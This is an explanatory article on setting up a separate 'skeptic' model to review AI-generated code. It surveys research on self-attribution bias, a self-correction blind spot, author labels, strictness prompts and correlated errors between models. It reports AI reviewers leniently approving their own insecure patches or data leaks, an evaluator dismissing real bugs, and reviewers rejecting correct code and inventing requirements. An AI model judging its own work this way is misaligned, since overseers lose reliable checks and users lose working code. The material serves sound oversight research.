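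A developer can remove these influences separately. Deleting the history removes the earlier decisions and most of the length, but it may leave the patch in the model's own turn. Pasting the patch into a user message changes the turn, even if the old discussion stays above it. The developer can also cut author labels, such as "you wrote this" or "this is another model's answer". Starting a fresh session with only the patch removes all of these influences, as long as the prompt doesn't mention an author. Most experiments change more than one of them at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

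### How models rate their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions presented in different formats. In the same-turn format, the model wrote a code patch and rated it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, a user message in a new conversation described the patch only as a proposed patch.

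The code correctness test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers kept bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would look plausible. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

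When OpenAI's GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh user turn, the AUROC was 0.99, which means the model put about 1 in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch in the wrong order. The AUROC was 0.89 (about 11 wrong pairs in 100) when the model rated the patch in the same response and 0.92 (about 8 in 100) when it rated the patch in a later turn.

Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, the measure of discriminability used earlier, the two scores are related by

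AUROC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The three AUROC scores then correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, 1.7 and 2.0. If a skeptic with each of these values flagged 10% of the right suggestions in the running example, it would pass about 4 of the 200 wrong ones in a fresh turn, 65 in the same turn and 48 in a later turn.

Explanations mostly made judges more lenient towards right and wrong answers alike. The own-turn formats instead made the model worse at telling passing patches from failing ones, because they raised its ratings of the failing ones more. This may be partly because passing patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. The 0.99 is also unusually good, so it isn't a reasonable expectation for fresh sessions in general.

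Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts in judgments of safety. They added comments to code repositories, written as if by the maintainers, that led the models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the format implied that the model had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 in the original conversation. The reverse also happened, but five to ten times less often.

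Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. When the researchers kept the patch in a user message and added that the model itself, or another model, had written it, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

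The bias is not universal. On ethical essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models became stricter on average when the format implied that the essay was their own. The conversations were short, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the bias grows over the hours of work before a real review.

### Why tests on other models' outputs miss the bias

Developers often test a checking model on stored examples, many written by people or other models. They can place each example in the checking model's own turn, as if it had just written it, and count the errors it misses. But Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when a model rates something it actually generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two own-turn formats, the AUROC was 0.99 in both.

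A developer who ran this test would miss any harm from reviewing in the same conversation. After deployment, the model would rate its own patches, and its performance could be closer to the 0.89 or 0.92 that GPT-5 achieved on its own work. A threshold chosen on the stored examples would then let through more bad patches than planned.

The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 also changes which model does the rating, so the researchers had many of the models rate one another's outputs. Ratings were inflated mostly when a model rated its own output, and the researchers infer that a model recognizes its own answer in some way. But the bias can also appear with stored examples. Ratings shifted on a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, although none of the rating models had generated the actions.

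Checking a suggestion in the same conversation is weaker but can cost less, because a follow-up question can reuse the computation already spent on the earlier text, while a fresh session has to process its material from the beginning. A developer who chooses the same conversation to save money should test the check on outputs the generator has just produced, placed where they will appear in actual use.

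### The same error in two different turns

The fresh format in that experiment changed both the turn and the conversation, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) changed only the turn. Each item paired a question with a wrong answer, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In one version, the model's response began with the wrong answer and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer. Tsui recorded whether the model reached the right answer. The 2,047 items included trivial questions, grade-school problems with inserted errors, and harder mathematics problems with errors that models had actually made.

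Fourteen open models, none of them reasoning models, had an average "self-correction blind spot" of 64.5%. Tsui defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the same error in the user's turn)

On the grade-school problems, the models averaged 18.3% accuracy with the error in their own turn and 88.1% with it in the user's, which gives a blind spot of about 79%. The formula compares two accuracy rates and does not follow individual errors, so the 64.5% is only roughly the share of errors that a model corrects for a user but misses in its own text. The blind spot can also be negative, as it was on these problems for one reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 91.6% with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with it in the user's.

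Tsui also intervened inside two small models to test whether the turn itself was responsible. Tsui averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions, then shifted the activity towards the user-turn state without changing the text. With the error in its own turn, Llama-3.1-8B solved 1.9% of the grade-school problems. The strongest shift raised this to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size produced 2.8%. With the error in the user's turn, the model solved 65.2%, so the intervention recovered about half of the difference.

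The blind spot probably comes from training data. In several collections of example conversations used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while collections generated by reasoning models contained many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning-model collections shrank its blind spot by 76%.

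The 64.5% overstates what moving the suggestion can achieve for a skeptic. Nobody asked the models to review anything in either version, whereas a skeptic is always told to look for errors. Adding only the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so an explicit request for a review could plausibly remove part of the blind spot without changing the turn.

Most of the errors were also ones the models had not made themselves. When Tsui gave three small open models their own uncorrected errors in a user message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may not have known enough to correct the rest. At those rates, a model shown its suggestions in the user's turn would correct about 9 to 22 of the 200 wrong ones in the running example.

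Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in this test, even though longer reasoning did not fix biased ratings. Both findings could be true because Tsui measured whether a model recovers from a mistake while it is still answering, while Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates finished work. A model might be good at correcting its mistakes as it answers and still rate finished work too generously.

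### Fresh sessions compared with self-review

Song compared four complete review procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. For example, one planted error made a function that counted business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each procedure.

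Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A reviewer will get a low F1 if it reports everything, which lowers precision, or only the one error it is sure of, which lowers recall.

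| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The item and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The full conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later audited the records and found that in one run of the single self-review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded that run because the descriptions might not have been genuine model output. The fresh session had also ranked first in only one of its three runs.

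After these corrections, only the advantage over a second self-review is statistically significant (p = 0.004). The difference from a fresh reviewer that saw the request narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.057), and the 1.5-point gap over one self-review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The experiment therefore supports the modest advice that a second review should take place in a fresh session, but it does not establish that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

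A language difference complicates even the surviving result, because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the self-reviews were in Korean. The net effect of this difference is unknown. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

The planted errors may also have made the fresh session look less useful than it is. The generator had not made these errors itself, so the conversation contained no decisions that led to them. Since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated their own actions, a test using the generator's own mistakes might show a larger benefit from a fresh session. Nobody has tested this possible explanation on these items.

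Because the reviewer that saw the request scored lower, a skeptic might do better without it. In a later experiment with reviewers from other companies, Song found that withholding the request slightly raised the scores of the two weaker reviewers but not of the strongest, though Song did not test these differences for significance. Most of the planted errors, such as false facts and contradictions, were visible without the request. But a skeptic can recognize other failures, such as a patch that solves the wrong problem, only if it has the user's requirements. It should therefore get those requirements, stated as criteria and without the surrounding discussion.

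### What author labels do

Seeing its earlier choice can make a model less likely to change its answer, even when that choice is shown as a single letter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked for a final answer, usually after giving it advice attributed to another model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

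A model can be right to keep its answer, but seeing that answer also made it overconfident. With no advice, its confidence in its first choice was almost exactly right when the choice was hidden, but too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model. The model being tested then changed its choice in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

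An explicit label mattered here, although it had little effect in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. The results may differ because the model can judge a patch by its content, whereas a bare "a" or "b" carries no information except that someone chose it.

Labels can also make a model defer too much. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied debate between copies of a model, where each copy saw one other copy's answer. The ordinary prompt labeled one answer as the copy's own "most recent opinion" and the other as coming from another agent. The anonymous prompt labeled them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

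When two agents disagreed, the researchers counted how often an agent adopted its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their mathematical model, the gap between the two is

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight of the peer label − weight of the self label)] ÷ total belief

Identical copies of a model should be equally likely to hold the better answer, so the difference in their beliefs averages out to zero over many questions. Any remaining gap between how often a model adopts its peer's answer and how often it keeps its own comes from the labels showing who wrote each answer. On medical exam questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the split was 51.2% to 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points.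 Labels pushed the agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

Removing the labels made the agents less likely to abandon correct answers. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which an agent gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of useful corrections fell by only 14.9%. Accuracy across the tests still stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues had expected this, because taking away a label gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

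A model can both favor its own answer and defer to a peer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to its first answer when that answer was visible, but also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify.

This evidence applies only indirectly to a skeptic, which, unlike an agent in a debate, has no earlier answer of its own to defend or abandon. Still, labeling who wrote the suggestion offers little benefit, and the effect is hard to predict. "Another model wrote this" might reduce a model's bias toward its own work or make it defer to a peer. It is simpler to write "here is a proposed patch" and leave the author out.

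### What a fresh session cannot remove

According to lecture slides from UT Austin on coordinating coding agents, a new context is "not automatically smarter". If the skeptic is a second copy of the generator, it has the same weights and training. Suppose the generator writes a patch that wrongly relies on a session library to renew its tokens automatically, because outdated documentation in its training data described the library that way. A fresh copy is likely to make the same mistake and accept the patch.

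In a small example from Song's own paper, a fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including two critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables, but flagged no problems with the references. Another fresh session, focused on the references, found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Neither session included the conversation that produced the draft, but only the one with the narrower task caught the false names.

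A fresh session can also lose useful information. In Song's experiment, the single self-review found 18% of the errors about the item's intended environment, while the fresh session found 13%. Song did not test that difference for significance, but it may have arisen because the conversation contained facts about the environment that the item did not. Copying those facts into the skeptic's prompt would fix this.

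A session that looks new may still contain the generator's conclusions. When a long conversation approaches its limit, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary, which Anthropic says keeps key decisions. A review done after that is still inside the generator's conversation. Claude Code also reads a project file of standing instructions at the start of every conversation. If the generator has added "the logout bug is fixed" to that file, a new session will begin with the generator's verdict.

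### What goes into the skeptic's context

For the first verdict, the skeptic should receive the following, all in a user message in a new session:

- The complete suggestion, with no author named.
- The task and its requirements, written as criteria. "Users must stay logged in for 30 days" is enough, without the discussion that led to it.
- Assumptions, definitions and constraints, as bare statements.
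- The material needed to check the suggestion, such as the surrounding code, the fault report or the documents a claim relies on.
- Raw results from outside the model, such as test output together with the command that produced it.

The following should stay out:

- The generator's reasoning.
- The conversation history, including any automatic summary of it.
- Earlier reviews, verdicts and approvals, whether they came from a model or a person.
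- Statements about who wrote the suggestion, including author lines in commit messages and phrases such as "my fix".
- Notes that the generator has saved in project files or a memory feature, unless they state a fact the skeptic needs. In that case the developer should check the fact and copy it in as an assumption.

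## Writing the skeptic's instructions

The instructions can change how the skeptic works even when the model and the material it reviews stay the same. They should set the goal of looking for failures rather than helping to finish the patch. They also define what counts as a failure, what order to work in and how strict to be. The answer format they set determines whether the developer gets only a "no" or a line number and a failing input.

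Instructions can't give the skeptic information it lacks. If it has the same outdated information about the session library as the generator, a stricter prompt won't correct it. The prompt may make the skeptic reject the patch for an unrelated reason, but then it will reject sound patches too. The remedy is to give the skeptic the current documentation.

### What strictness costs

One sentence in the prompt can ask the judge to be stricter. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, includes a strict persona whose prompt ends "If uncertain, lower the score", and a lenient one whose prompt tells the judge to reward effort. Models respond readily to this kind of wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged the same items under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Between 32.0% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to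 safe, and many of these changes were on clear cases.

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong. If new wording moves only the skeptic's threshold, and its discriminability (d′) stays at 1.8, the developer can choose among settings like these:

| Right suggestions flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94 | 24 | 80% |
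| 10% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 50% | 193 | 400 | 33% |

Going from 10% to 30% catches 40 more errors and adds 160 false alarms, or four wasted reviews for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than wasting four reviews. Going from 30% to 50% catches 13 more errors and adds another 160 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra error.

As the generator improves, a stricter prompt also adds more false alarms for each extra error it catches. If only 50 of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong, flagging 30% of the correct suggestions instead of 10% would catch 10 more errors and add 190 false alarms. The share of flags that point to real errors would fall from 27% to 14%. A prompt may therefore become too strict when the generator is upgraded.

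### Harsh prompts and detailed prompts

Asking a judge to be harsh lowers its scores but doesn't necessarily make them better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS 120B use nine criteria, such as fluency and coherence, to score explanations that four models had written for 400 items. When Overton added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair, most average scores fell and the scores spread out more.

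The effect on coherence scores was largest for GPT-OSS's own explanations, which dropped from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5, while the other three models lost between 0.39 and 0.53 points. Relevance scores stayed at or just below 5. The ordinary prompt had already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the test compared two critical prompts. Since nobody had established which explanations were good, the wider spread in scores could reflect sharper judgment or more noise.

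In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions with known answers, using three prompts. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, the middle one added more detailed instructions and four examples, and the longest added principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt, but the kind of error did. False acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600, so the split would go from roughly 17 false acceptances and 4 false rejections to 11 and 10.

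These judges had an easier job than a skeptic, because the prompt gave them the correct answer to compare with. The long prompt also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the examples, the principles or the procedure made the judges stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts because added detail didn't improve accuracy. That advice fits a benchmark better than a code review, where one false acceptance can do more harm than several false rejections.

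### Hints about the expected verdict

A prompt can shift the threshold without mentioning strictness. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. Half of the 870 pieces did. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the sentence in front of it. The table gives the effect of the more alarming wording in each pair, in percentage points averaged over the eight models.

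| Alarming wording, compared with reassuring wording | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Identify violations of secure coding guidelines / verify that the code follows them | +19.6 | +18.3 |
| A missed flaw can cause a breach / recognizing safe code avoids delays | +25.2 | +26.1 |
| An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE / SAFE | +14.6 | +14.0 |
| The code did not pass / passed its security checks | +11.9 | +13.5 |

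In every pair, the models caught more flaws, but their false alarms rose by almost the same amount. The averages for the stated verdicts also combine opposite reactions. When the prompt called the code VULNERABLE instead of SAFE, the share of flaws caught rose by 28 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell by 9 for GPT-5.2. A developer can't correct for such a hint without testing the particular model.

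Shahriar and colleagues also ran a neutral prompt as a baseline. Asking for violations raised detection by 16 points over that baseline. The warning about breaches had almost no effect, but the remark about avoiding delays lowered detection by 25 points. A developer tired of false alarms might well add such a remark, and the extra missed errors could do far more harm than the false alarms it prevents.

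Not all of the extra detections identified the real flaw. GPT-5.2 passed nine flawed pieces of code under the neutral prompt but flagged them when the prompt said a senior security engineer had written them. Scoring only the verdicts would count all nine as successes, but the model named the actual flaw in only two cases and part of it in two more. In one of the other five, the program would crash on duplicate names, but the model reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory no longer in use) that did not exist.

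This was a very hard test. When the models flagged a piece of code, they were right only 49% to 55% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Their explanations could also be no longer than ten words. The experiment is good evidence that wording doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, but weaker evidence about how wording affects a skeptic that can already do the job.

### Finding faults in correct code

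Developers need a reviewer to explain problems and fix them, but asking for both can make a model reject more correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found this effect and calls it overcorrection. The study gave five models more than 1,400 short Python programs, half of them correct, with a written requirement for each. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

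On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 58.5% when also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when asked for a repair as well. But Mistral's small model rejected slightly fewer correct programs on the same set when it had to explain its verdict.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and found that many of the programs labeled correct were not. In the original release, the tests for one of the three benchmarks were never run. Farrag excluded the programs whose labels disagreed with stronger tests, but later found real defects in 79 of the remaining programs labeled correct. A reviewer had already named the defect in at least 29 of them.

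| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, only labels that stronger tests confirmed | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels corrected after further checks | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Overcorrection remains after the corrections but is much smaller than the original study suggested. On the final labels, the models missed 1.0% of the buggy programs with the short prompt and 0.8% with the full one. Their d′ comes to about 4.1 and 4.0, so the longer prompt seems to have moved the threshold without improving detection. At these rates, the 800 right suggestions in the running example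 would produce 47 false alarms instead of 30.

In return, the developer gets an explanation of the bug and a proposed repair. When the reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their repairs passed the tests. Other models classified 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the planted bug. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the full prompt adds two false alarms and supplies about nine working repairs.

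Asking for an explanation is probably justified despite the two false alarms, but asking for a repair is riskier. When reviewers rejected programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% of their repairs failed the tests or did not run. A cautious approach is to ask for the verdict and evidence first, then request a repair in a separate call once someone has confirmed the fault. Farrag mentions a similar two-step workflow, which remains untested.

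The reasons models gave for rejecting supposedly correct code suggest that a prompt should demand a way to check each objection. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these reasons. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the task did not contain, 13.2% claimed a boundary mistake, such as "less than" in place of "at most", and 11.7% misread the requirement. Some of these objections were presumably right, since some of the code was wrongly labeled correct, but a developer can't tell which ones if the skeptic offers no way to check.

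Letting the skeptic run code doesn't solve this unless the instructions specify what it should run. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, which could run Python. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it issued commands, the agent ran only its own version of the submitted program, so it tested its fix without checking whether its objection to the original was correct. The agent missed no bugs, but it rejected 18.2% of the correct programs.

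### Deciding what to check before judging

A skeptic that lists the requirements before judging has less room to invent new ones. Jin and Chen's earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), proposes a two-phase prompt. The model first lists what the code has to do, including inputs, outputs and edge cases, then audits the code against each item before giving a verdict. Jin and Chen report that this reduced overcorrection.

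In a related result, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that a judge model compared answers more consistently when it wrote its own rubric first. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared six answers in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. Writing the rubric reduced its contradictions on reversed pairs by 16.1% and the logical inconsistencies in its rankings by 11.0%. A judge can be consistently wrong, so these results are evidence that the rubric made its criteria steadier, but they don't show that the criteria were better.

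Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described in March 2026 how much work it took to make a separate evaluator skeptical. The evaluator was a Claude model that clicked through web applications built by another Claude agent. Rajasekaran found it easier to tune this evaluator than to make the building agent critical of its own work, but the evaluator was a poor tester at first. It would find a real problem, then reason that the problem didn't matter and approve the work. It also tested only the obvious paths and missed subtler bugs.

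Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, found where its judgment differed from his, and revised the prompt over several rounds to fix those differences. The instructions also replaced broad questions with narrower ones. For visual design, "Is this design beautiful?" became a question about whether the page followed stated principles, and scored examples showed the evaluator how to apply them. For the applications, the two agents agreed before each stage on what "done" would mean. Every criterion had a minimum score, and a stage failed if it missed any of them. One stage had 27 criteria.

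The tuned evaluator reported bugs precisely enough for the generator to act on them, though it still missed small layout problems and bugs deep inside features. The standard throughout was one developer's opinion. Such tuning moves an evaluator toward both that developer's idea of a fault and their threshold for reporting one, and a reader of the logs can't tell the two effects apart.

### An example prompt

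Suppose the generator proposes this twelve-line patch for the random logouts. When the function returns `None`, the user has to log in again.

```
 1  def current_session(request, store):
 2      token = request.cookies.get("session")
 3      if token is None:
 4          return None
 5      session = store.get(token)
 6      if session is None or session.expires_at < now():
 7          return None
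 8      remaining = session.expires_at - now()
 9      if remaining < ONE_DAY:
10          session.expires_at = now() + THIRTY_DAYS
11          store.save(session)
12      return session
```

The skeptic could receive the following prompt, with the actual material in place of the descriptions:

```
GOAL
Look for ways in which the change below fails the requirements.
It may fail several of them or none.

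REQUIREMENTS
R1. A user who returns within 30 days of the last visit is still
    logged in.
R2. A user who stays away for more than 30 days must log in again.
R3. The existing tests pass.

ASSUMPTIONS (you may dispute these)
A1. A new session lasts 30 days.
A2. The browser keeps the cookie until the user logs out.

MATERIAL
- the change, with line numbers
- the code that calls it
- the fault report
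- the test command and its full output
- the current documentation for the session store

The skeptic should work in a fixed order. For each requirement, it should first write down what the code must do and give two examples, one of them at a boundary. It should then trace each example through the change as submitted, not through a rewritten version. Next, it should list every possible failure and try to confirm each one. It should give its verdict last.

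OBJECTIONS
For each objection, give:
- the requirement that fails
- the line or lines responsible
- evidence that another person can check: a sequence of events
  with the expected and actual results, a test that fails on the
  submitted code, or a passage that the change contradicts
- the severity: high, medium or low
Report a confirmed failure even if its severity is low.
Do not object to style, speed or anything else outside the
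requirements. Do not write a fix.
List suspicions you cannot confirm under UNCONFIRMED, and say
what would confirm or rule out each one.

VERDICT
FAULT FOUND: at least one objection has checkable evidence.
NO FAULT FOUND: you checked every requirement and confirmed no
failure.
CANNOT DECIDE: you need something that is missing. Name it.
```

The goal directs the skeptic to look for faults, and "or none" makes clear that an empty list is acceptable. Nothing in the prompt suggests which verdict the developer expects, with the partial exception of the test output. A row of passes is reassuring, but the skeptic can at least see what the tests covered.

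The developer writes the requirements, because a model that wrote its own might leave out the one the generator overlooked. Numbering them makes it easy to spot an objection that rests on an invented requirement. The separate severity rating is meant to keep the skeptic from dismissing a real fault because it seems minor, as Rajasekaran saw a model do.

The prompt sets strictness through its standard of evidence, which the developer can adjust openly, and never uses words such as "harsh" or "critical". For an ordinary change, only confirmed objections might count as flags. For a change to the login system, unconfirmed suspicions might count too, though this would produce more false alarms, as described above. The list of suspicions also records faults that the skeptic noticed but couldn't demonstrate. For a factual claim instead of a patch, the evidence would usually be a passage from a source.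 Each part of the prompt addresses an observed problem, but nobody has tested the whole prompt.

The patch does have a fault, and a good objection to it would read like this:

> R1 fails at line 9. A user logs in on day 0, so the session expires on day 30. The user visits on day 28, but line 9 does not renew the session because two days remain. The user returns on day 40, 12 days after the last visit, and should still be logged in, but line 7 returns None. The severity is high.

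A developer can follow the dates in a minute or turn them into a test. The objection also explains the complaint, since logouts that depend on the timing of earlier visits would look random to users. Models can produce objections of this quality. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku reviewed a faulty greatest-common-divisor function. It traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code and showed that the function would keep calling itself with 14 and 21.

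A bad objection to the same patch might read:

> The renewal logic is fragile and may fail in edge cases. Simultaneous requests could corrupt the session. The function should also verify the token's signature and log every renewal. Severity: high.

The first sentence is true and points to the right part of the code, but it gives no failing case, so the developer would have to find the fault from scratch. The remark about simultaneous requests describes no sequence of events, and the requirements mention neither signatures nor logging. A developer who added signatures and logging and then closed the review would still have users logged out on day 40.

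## Why different models make the same mistakes

A fresh copy of the generator has the same outdated information about the session library, and no prompt will correct it. Using another company's model as the skeptic helps only if that model has different misconceptions, but models from different companies share many misconceptions.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Under the same assumption, the chance of a majority failure falls exponentially as teams add versions, according to *N-Version Programming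 with Coding Agents* (2026).

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts, as Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Their model carries over to a generator and a skeptic. Let b be the chance that the generator makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the skeptic would miss an error there. Then

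share of tasks with a missed error = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the generator are also hard for the skeptic. In the running example, b averages 0.20 and t averages 0.30, so the skeptic misses 60 errors per 1,000 suggestions if the covariance is zero. If half the tasks are easy, with b and t both at 0.10, and half are hard, with b at 0.30 and t at 0.50, the averages are the same, but the skeptic misses 80 errors per 1,000 suggestions, 5 on the easy tasks and 75 on the hard ones.

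This happens even if the two models have nothing in common. Ghanem argues that a common origin makes it worse, because a model treats the kinds of flaws it tends to produce as normal, and so tends not to flag them. The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that teams forced to use different methods could in principle make fewer shared mistakes than independence would predict, if each method is strong where the other is weak.

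Two 2026 papers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. By Ghanem's account, they found substantial common-mode failure, in which several programs fail from the same cause. Some of those causes may lie outside the models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reviews earlier work that identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of common faults. Other work found that using several versions can still make a system usefully more reliable, even when their failures are not independent.

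### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of shared errors in language models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. Excluding the other questions matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

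| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance rates differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

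Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, which is public only for the open models on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models, which is six times the effect of a shared company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds only 5 points. The two strongest models from two different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

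Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, which marked another model's answer right if it matched their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they passed wrong answers when they had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers differed. A skeptical model that solves a task first and then compares answers can fail in both ways.

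Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them. Both would be right on 64%, and they would pick the same wrong option on just over 1%. If they agree on 80% instead, their similarity is 0.42, where 0 means that they agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would. CAPA refines this measure by using the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

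Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, including models from outside their own family. This link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

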